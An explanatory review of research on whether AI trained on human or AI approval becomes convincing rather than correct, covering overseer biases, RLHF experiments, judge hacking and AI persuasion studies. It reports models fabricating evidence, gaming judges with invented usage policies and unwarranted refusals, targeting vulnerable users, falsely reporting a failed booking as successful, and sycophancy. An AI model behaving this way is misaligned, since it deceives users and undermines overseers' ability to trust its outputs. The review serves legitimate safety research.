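People may also defer to the AI itself because of automation bias, the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how both affect scalable oversight, the attempt to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

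Recchia and colleagues first reanalysed an encouraging result from 2022. Bowman and colleagues had found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. But in 399 answers to factual exam questions, Recchia and colleagues found that people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and that those who sent none did best. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern, but a timed reading task showed no relationship between accuracy and the number of messages.

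Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, so it provides less oversight as models improve. The message counts are only weak evidence that participants used it, since people may simply send more messages about harder questions.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They could talk to GPT-3.5, whose own answers were right 75% of the time. Participants who only talked to the model scored 69%, significantly worse than if they had copied its answers. Those who first read the model's arguments for both options scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's own score. According to the longer 2025 version of the paper by Recchia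 and colleagues, participants shifted towards the model's answer about half as far when it was wrong as when it was right (0.80 against 1.51 in log-odds). So they could partly detect the model's mistakes, but on average they still shifted towards its wrong answers.

The main experiment gave people much more time. It involved 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question they:

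- estimated the probability of each option;
- read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time";
- revised their estimate;
- researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer. They scored 73% and the others scored 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.19). GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so after about 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had accepted every answer. The suggestions appeared to lower scores in the first of two waves of participants (72% against 74%), but not in the second.

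Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, although it raised their confidence in the right answers more. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support. They may often have been looking in the wrong place, since experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions for the questions it got wrong would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

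It is debatable how much of this is confirmation bias. Looking for a contradiction and not finding one is some evidence that an answer is right. Every participant also saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so the experiment can't show what they would have concluded without it. Either way, the result is bad for approval-based training, because these evaluators would have approved of wrong answers more strongly after checking them. Recchia and colleagues caution that experts, or people using stronger methods of oversight, might do better.

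### AI judges

AI evaluators make systematic errors too. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. Claude 2's reward model scored this answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Since the bare corrections gave no reasons, the 95% figure may partly reflect a bias toward longer or more detailed answers.

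Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The mistaken beliefs were someone else's, so when the crowdworkers preferred a false answer, it was because they found it convincing rather than because it flattered them.

Sharma and colleagues then used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. This selection reduced sycophancy overall, which is evidence that an imperfect judge doesn't always make things worse. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always ranked truthful answers above sycophantic ones. The reward model did better when the conversation it scored began with the user asking for truthful answers.

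*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines other biases of AI preference models, including biases towards length, jargon and vagueness. An AI judge that compares two answers may also favour whichever comes first or last. Developers can cancel out this position bias by having the judge compare each pair in both orders. Length bias is harder to correct because the longer answer is sometimes better.

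The instructions that developers give an AI judge can also introduce errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. A small language model trained using judge instructions that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained using instructions that played them down. This effect is modest given that the values were selected to cause trouble, and values chosen at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

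Averaging many verdicts from one AI judge also helps less than averaging verdicts from many people, because the AI's verdicts share the same biases while people's biases partly differ. But developers can cheaply test an AI judge on thousands of questions with known answers, which would be expensive with people.

### What training, time, money and tools can fix

Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and well-motivated raters and combining their judgments more carefully, but they didn't test this. The results from Community Alignment and SciArena are consistent with better-chosen raters or instructions helping, but they don't prove it, because the questions and answers differed too.

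Extra time had little effect in the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues. A financial incentive had no significant effect in their preliminary experiment, but this was a weak test. Participants could earn £6 if an AI that imitated their way of questioning became at least 10 percentage points more accurate, and nobody achieved this. A bonus for correct answers might work better.

Tools had mixed results. GPT-4's research suggestions didn't improve people's accuracy. Reading arguments for both options made people more accurate when GPT-3.5 was wrong, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the overall gain in accuracy wasn't significant.

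Steyvers and colleagues had more success with the wording of explanations. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations would rate a right answer above a wrong one about 59–60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time, so the models had useful information that their explanations didn't convey. The gap narrowed when the researchers kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence ("I am not sure", for example, when its confidence was low). But participants' own answers to the questions became no more accurate. The method also relies on models expressing their uncertainty honestly, and approval-based training works against that if raters prefer confident answers.

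Developers can also correct for known biases after collecting the ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data for the kinds of claims where raters reward undeserved agreement, and rebalancing it before training. This requires knowing which claims are wrong, so the method is least useful on questions the developers can't answer either.

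## Do models trained on approval become convincing rather than correct?

Raters' biases matter for training only if models learn to exploit them. To test this, experimenters need questions whose answers they know but the evaluator doesn't. They can then check whether training raises approval more than accuracy, and whether the evaluator accepts a larger share of wrong answers afterwards.

### Raters with a few minutes to decide

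Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran this test with people as the final judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). One task came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. One version used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and another used one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

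In the other task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from a benchmark called APPS. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had an average of 34 tests. A pilot study had shown that people checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

The researchers then hired people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. For APPS, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

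| Reward used in training | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after | People's verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, people did worse than chance. On the programs, at least, they tried just as hard after RLHF as before, spending slightly longer and writing slightly more tests.

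Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and the invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The model's wrong programs also became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. A model rewarded for correctness instead of approval became more accurate and misled people far less often.

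Few people could read a 5,000-token QuALITY passage, about 3,700 words, in the three minutes allowed, so evaluators must often have judged the argument without knowing the text well.

### What the model and its judge couldn't see

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found more serious flaws in the experiment's code when they set out to build on it, and they describe them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the QuALITY task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument from the model being trained, but not the story, so it couldn't check the argument against the text. The model being trained received only the beginning of the story, cut to about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it rated about 86–88% of them as lacking the information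 needed to answer the question.

Under these conditions, honesty could rarely increase the reward. If neither the model nor its judge can tell which answer is correct, the model can only guess and make the guess sound good. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the trained model chose the same option (A in some runs, B in others) about 98% of the time. Reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original.

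They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. To fit it, they replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that accepts longer inputs. They also had the model reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to include a warning not to trust quotations that didn't match the story. Accuracy rose to above 70% during training, and higher approval no longer came with lower accuracy.

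The missing story may not be the whole explanation. When Chandna and colleagues put the cuts back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as reward rose. So the new model or the new instructions also made a difference, though the researchers didn't test which. However, they counted only falling accuracy as reward hacking, so they would not have counted rising approval with flat accuracy, which is closer to what Wen and colleagues had reported.

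Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings and did no human study. They didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model, although it had the same blind spot. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense, unreadable code. They didn't test whether fixing this would change the result, but said they would be somewhat surprised if it accounted for most of the effect. They also didn't measure how convincing the repaired model's remaining errors were, which matters because a model's errors can become harder to catch even as it makes fewer of them.

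Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model's flaws were part of the design. They said they withheld the story to simulate real evaluators who don't have time to check a long reference text. They added that developers with less computing power than the largest companies commonly cut long inputs. They maintained that the deception was unintended, saying they had not prompted, trained or directly rewarded the model to deceive people, but accepted that intention is a spectrum and that people could disagree about where to draw the line. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper doesn't mention these features, and that in the earlier experiments it drew on, judges who couldn't read the story had other help, such as automatically verified quotations.

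People approved more of the wrong answers after training, and no later study has contradicted this for these models. But the QuALITY results no longer support the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because most developers would try hard to avoid training a model on questions it can't answer. The programming result is better evidence for that claim, though it is untested.

The QuALITY experiment also doesn't match the situation that worries Christiano and others, in which the model knows the answer and the evaluator can't check it. The model and the evaluator both lacked the story in the original experiment and both had it in the repaired one. Neither team gave the full story to the model alone, which would have been a more revealing test.

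### Answers that convince an AI judge

Experiments with AI judges come closer to that situation, because researchers can hide an answer key from the judge while still showing the model the problem. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school maths. The model wrote answers, judged them itself without the key, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou's answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept the model's accuracy at about 20%.

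The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% during training, while accuracy stayed at 20–21%. Much of the gap existed before training, when the judge already passed more than three times as many answers as were correct. Training widened it from 51 points to 74. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the answer key, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's pass rate didn't rise relative to accuracy.

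The wrong answers also fooled judges that were not used in training. Gemma 3 12B accepted 76% of the wrong answers the model gave before training and 92% of those it gave afterward, while Llama 3.1 8B went from 48% to 57%. Even a panel that required judges from all three model families to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. The wrong answers accepted after training were shorter on average and cleanly laid out, but their arithmetic was faulty, so the model had not simply learned to pad its answers.

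Zhou also shows why the problem is worse on hard questions. If A is accuracy, F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and M is the share of correct answers that it rejects, then:

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − A) × F − A × M

The gap can therefore never exceed 1 − A. The judge can overstate an accuracy of 20% by up to 80 points, but an accuracy of 90% by only 10. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, it got 76–88% of the problems right, and the gap after training was 9 to 13 points. Even a judge that is easy to fool can produce a small gap if few answers are wrong. In one of these runs, the judge still accepted 54% of the few wrong answers.

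Zhou nearly eliminated the problem by making the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell from 72% to about 1%, and using this procedure as the reward prevented the gap from forming during training. It works because a judge that compares answers will accept a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake itself, and this judge got only about 7% of the problems wrong when solving them alone. The procedure therefore offers much less protection on questions the judge can't answer itself.

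Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained smaller models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on the same kind of problem, in 12 pairings with fixed judges. Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. Accuracy collapsed under weak judges. Under one judge with about a billion parameters, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, by which point the judge accepted nearly every answer. Under the strongest judge, accuracy held steady but acceptance still rose. That judge accepted a solution that was correct until its last line, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

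Judges that were better at telling right from wrong at the start were generally fooled less deeply. Wang also tested the idea from Kenton and colleagues (2026) that what matters is how far the model surpasses its judge. In two comparisons planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled sooner, which counts against that idea. But nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, so the experiment provides little evidence about weak judges supervising strong models.

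In a control run that rewarded correct answers, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5 points, so its lack of progress was specific to training on the judge's approval. The smaller model gained no detectable accuracy even in the control run, so its flat results can't be attributed to the judge. Wang's and Zhou's papers are both single-author preprints about school maths. They show that a model can quickly learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, but not how large the effect is for frontier models.

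### When there is no answer key

Experimenters also have no answer key for tasks such as creative writing. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a strong AI judge, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. Training against small judges that scored answers without reasoning first led to the same kind of over-optimization. Small judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, because the models trained against them also scored very well with the strong judge.

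When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the models had learned to refuse the request, claim that it violated a usage policy, invent a policy to fit the request, and add an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way had a win rate of about 90% against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, even though the researchers had already added instructions to guard against outputs designed to manipulate the score.

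This shows that a fairly weak model can find a strategy that fools much stronger AI judges, and that agreement between two judges isn't proof of quality. But it isn't evidence that people would be fooled, because anyone who asked for a poem and received a made-up usage policy would see that something had gone wrong.

Other effects of training for approval are harder to spot. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds of misleading language, including weasel words and paltering. Paltering is misleading people with true statements, so a fact-checker who looked only for false ones would miss it. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, 48% more than before. All four kinds of misleading language also became more common in one benchmark, Marketplace.

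### Learning from users' reactions

Developers can also train on ratings from a chatbot's users, usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings cost nothing and reflect what customers like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that they are also easier to game than paid annotators' ratings. A model usually has no information about the annotator rating its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, so a model can learn tricks that work on particular users.

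Suppose a reply delights 2% of raters and repels everyone else. If the model couldn't tell which raters it had, the reply would lose almost every time, and training would make it rarer. A model that could recognize the 2% from their messages could give the reply only to them and treat everyone else properly, which would earn it more approval than treating everyone properly.

Williams and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B and users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, the simulated users discussed personal problems, such as a temptation to use drugs. The researchers described a few users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and had them approve of replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the other users appropriate advice. It still learned to do so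 when the descriptions of these users didn't call them gullible.

In another scenario, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs-down, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a second AI system to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of it instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Mixing in standard safety training data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the conversations about personal problems, even when the safety data made up as much as three quarters of the total.

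The obvious weakness of these experiments is that the users were simulated. The researchers decided what these users would reward, and in many cases designed them to give the most approval to harmful behaviour. The experiments therefore show that models can learn to find and target such users if they exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough and plausibly exists. They also cited the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people, but critics including Carroll, who co-led the work on simulated users, have since weakened that support. He and his co-authors still accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on user feedback has already had this effect in deployed systems.

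### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, describes the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes them to too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

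OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". This was the company's own early assessment. It called the thumbs signal only a likely contributor and didn't publish an experiment isolating its effect.

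Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' concerns because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

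So approval misled OpenAI, probably in training and certainly in deciding to launch. The company noticed the problem within about two days by monitoring how people used the model and what they said about it. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage and restored the previous version over the following day. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when user trials look good.

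The episode is evidence that approval-based training can make a widely used product worse in a way its makers didn't want. It is weaker evidence that such training makes models less truthful, because OpenAI described flattery and bad advice but didn't report whether the model's factual answers became less accurate.

### Would developers notice in time?

Some AI safety researchers doubt that an AI exploiting a flawed reward will cause a catastrophe without warning. They expect that before any system does something terrible to earn approval, weaker systems will do milder things for the same reason, and developers will notice. On this view, the main harm from a bad reward signal is a less useful AI. They consider separately whether bad rewards could also make a model misaligned in more general ways, such as secretly working against its developers.

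The GPT-4o episode fits this prediction quite well. The failure was milder than what pessimists fear, it became obvious within days, and OpenAI changed its procedures as a result. Liu and colleagues also found the fake usage policies by reading the outputs. The general problem is now well known in the field.

But GPT-4o's sycophancy was easy to detect once the model was in public use, because it flattered a great many people and flattery is easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues tested their manipulative models on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and many scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference in scores. Some models that had also received safety training scored better but were still harmful to susceptible users.

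Reading a model's reasoning may help only a little. When Williams and colleagues gave a model a private scratchpad, it often openly discussed manipulating the user, but it almost always justified its harmful replies as good for them. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' RLHF model.

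Noticing a failure also helps only if the repair removes it. In the booking experiment, users would eventually have discovered the lies when they had no ticket. The filter removed those lies but left a form of manipulation that users might never discover. Ngo and colleagues warned about this outcome, although here it came from a simulation, and other filters did reduce harmful behaviour in some scenarios.

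Developers have a better chance if they keep a set of questions with known answers and compare the judge's approval with the model's accuracy on them throughout training, as Zhou did. A widening gap would be an early warning. The method assumes that a model that answers these questions honestly is also honest on questions without an answer key. That is reasonable if training has made all its answers slightly more persuasive and less reliable, but much riskier if the model has learned to tell which evaluators can be fooled, as the one trained on simulated users did.

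## Are more persuasive AI systems less accurate?

If persuasion and accuracy conflict, an AI system that gets better at changing minds should also make more false claims. Researchers can test this on people without training a model on their approval. They tell a model to argue for a position, measure how much people's opinions change, and check whether the model's factual claims are true.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured both how persuasive language models were and how accurate their claims were. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared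 them with a control group who had no persuasive conversation. An AI fact-checker with web access then rated the accuracy of the 466,769 checkable claims the models had made.

### Pushing a model to persuade

The fact-checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall, but accuracy varied a lot with how the researchers or the models' developers had made a model more persuasive.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
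|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | +1.8 | Higher |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Sending the reply that a reward model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Using GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |

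(The first three rows are for open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way.)

Larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate, presumably because they have learned more. But when a different prompt or different post-training (the training that follows a model's initial learning from text) made a model of roughly the same size more persuasive, it also made the model less accurate. This second comparison is more relevant here, because approval-based training also changes a model's behaviour without making it bigger. Prompting and post-training also had the largest effects on persuasiveness. Post-training increased it by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%, while giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point.

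The reward model in the third row comes closest to approval-based training. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far people's opinions would move. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-n sampling with predicted belief change as the score instead of approval. The method raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or slightly exceeded that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

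The loss of accuracy was real but small. Choosing among about 12 replies is mild optimization pressure, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of heavy pressure. The method increased persuasiveness less in models that large developers had already post-trained (0.6 points on average), perhaps because their draft replies differed less from one another.

The drop between the two versions of GPT-4o was much larger. The researchers couldn't see OpenAI's post-training methods, so nobody outside the company can tell whether approval-based training or some other change made the model more persuasive or less accurate. The sycophantic update of April 2025 can't explain the drop, because it came after the March version.

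### False claims or more claims?

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less persuasive than facts.

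Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the false claims were a byproduct of making more claims, rather than the cause of the added persuasion. When they told a large Llama model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. And once they accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others.

The first of these tests is weak because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The byproduct explanation is still plausible, since a model that has to supply 25 facts will probably run out of facts it knows well and move on to doubtful ones.

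Inaccuracy can be a serious problem even if it is only a byproduct of making AI more persuasive. In the combinations of model, prompt and training that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the AI shifted people's views by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. It made 22.1 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate instead of 16.0%. It therefore made about three times as many true claims and seven times as many false ones.

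These accuracy figures rely on an AI fact-checker. Its ratings correlated well with those of two professionals (0.84), but the professionals checked only 198 messages, all written by the older GPT-4o. Nobody made the same comparison for the newer models, whose accuracy fell most.

### What listeners failed to notice

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared newer AI systems with people who are good at persuasion. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had text conversations with a person or an AI, without being told which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. In the first three experiments, the models argued for UK policy positions and were instructed to rely on information.

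| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowdworkers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of them two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by 1.0 point, which wasn't statistically significant.

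The AI no longer outperformed the coached debaters when the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With the limits in place, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Claude Opus 4.6 was also more persuasive than professional canvassers when real money was at stake. In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to Claude raised it by about 21 pence.

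Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so an AI doesn't have to be less truthful than people to out-persuade them. But participants seemed largely unable to notice inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up". Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion and with the feeling of having learned a lot. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

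If evaluators judge answers as these participants did, a false claim raises their approval about as much as a true one. Training on that approval would favour making many claims, not false claims in particular, and accuracy would fall if the extra claims were less reliable.

In both studies, the researchers could check only the supporting facts, not whether people ended up with more accurate beliefs, because a policy position isn't true or false in the way a factual claim is. Experiments on conspiracy theories come closer to testing whether people's beliefs become more accurate.

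### Arguing people out of false beliefs

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds. Belief fell 16.8 points more than in a control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second, or about 20% of its starting level. Two months after the first experiment, the researchers found no sign that the effect had faded.

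The AI did this while staying accurate. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

*Science* has since published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which describes inconsistencies between the paper's manuscript and its published analysis in how the researchers screened participants. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers reanalysed the data and say the findings stand. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data with a slightly smaller sample, and their revised summary still gives a reduction of about 20%.

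*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) later used the same method, and belief fell again. Theories about events that have only just happened are a harder test because there is little evidence to cite, but *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method works on them too. The researchers tested it on 1,514 people who held conspiracy beliefs about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk (New Atlas, *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*). The chatbot admitted when there wasn't enough information to draw a conclusion.

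These experiments show that an AI can be both persuasive and accurate, at least when it argues for the truth, but not that its accuracy made it persuasive. To test that, someone had to use the same method to argue against the truth.

### Arguing people into them

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, and a model then argued for or against it. Belief started near the middle of the scale, so it could rise about as much as it could fall. An AI fact-checker rated 91% of the theories as false, so arguing against them usually meant arguing for the truth.

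| Model | Arguing for: rise in belief (points) | Arguing against: fall in belief (points) | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

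(Claude, Grok and Gemini had explicit permission to invent evidence.)

Without the instruction to be truthful, GPT-4o raised belief about as much as it lowered it. Which direction worked better varied among the other three models, with no consistent advantage for the truth. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5). Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* mentions a study in which people persuaded by the debunking chatbot mostly credited its rational, evidence-based approach. They may well have been right about what persuaded them, but people who heard invented evidence were also impressed.

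Truth did have an advantage in some respects. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments against a theory also reduced the share of people willing to post online in support of it by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it from Claude or Grok raised that share by less than 9 points, which wasn't statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. That is good for public discussion, but an evaluator rating an answer is probably more like someone forming a private belief.

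False beliefs were also easy to correct. When a second conversation rebutted the AI's false claims, belief fell below its starting level. But this correction came immediately, from a system instructed to rebut specific false claims. An evaluator who has just approved a false answer usually isn't corrected this way.

### When lying helps

Telling GPT-4o to be truthful cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by almost two thirds but barely affected its ability to debunk them. This seems to conflict with the 2025 finding that fabrication added nothing. One likely reason is that advocates on either side of a policy question can find plenty of true facts to use, whereas someone arguing that the moon landing was faked can find few.

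Part of the drop occurred because the truthful model didn't promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate information. Belief fell by 14 points in that 15%. But even when the model did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect. The average number of substantive checkable claims per conversation hardly changed (12.6 before and 12.0 after, counting both directions), so a shortage of claims probably doesn't explain the weaker effect. The groups were recruited separately, so the comparison is less secure than one from a single randomized experiment.

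The models that made more false claims weren't more persuasive, however. When the models promoted theories, the share of claims that were false was about half as large for Claude as for Grok or Gemini, but Claude raised belief at least as much. With only three models, other differences between them could easily explain this.

The AI could also persuade people without lying much. In the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, GPT-4o without the truthfulness instruction still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11 or 12 points. Costello and colleagues describe this as paltering, where the model picked suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them. The accuracy figures in the political studies don't measure paltering either, so they could understate how misleading a persuasive conversation was.

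Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually didn't comply when told to promote a conspiracy theory. It argued against the theory 62.5% of the time and refused 15.6% of the time, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. This shows that a capable model can resist an instruction to mislead people. But the truth had an advantage because the model usually wouldn't argue for the theory, so the result doesn't show that listeners had become better at recognizing the truth.

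### Persuasion on request

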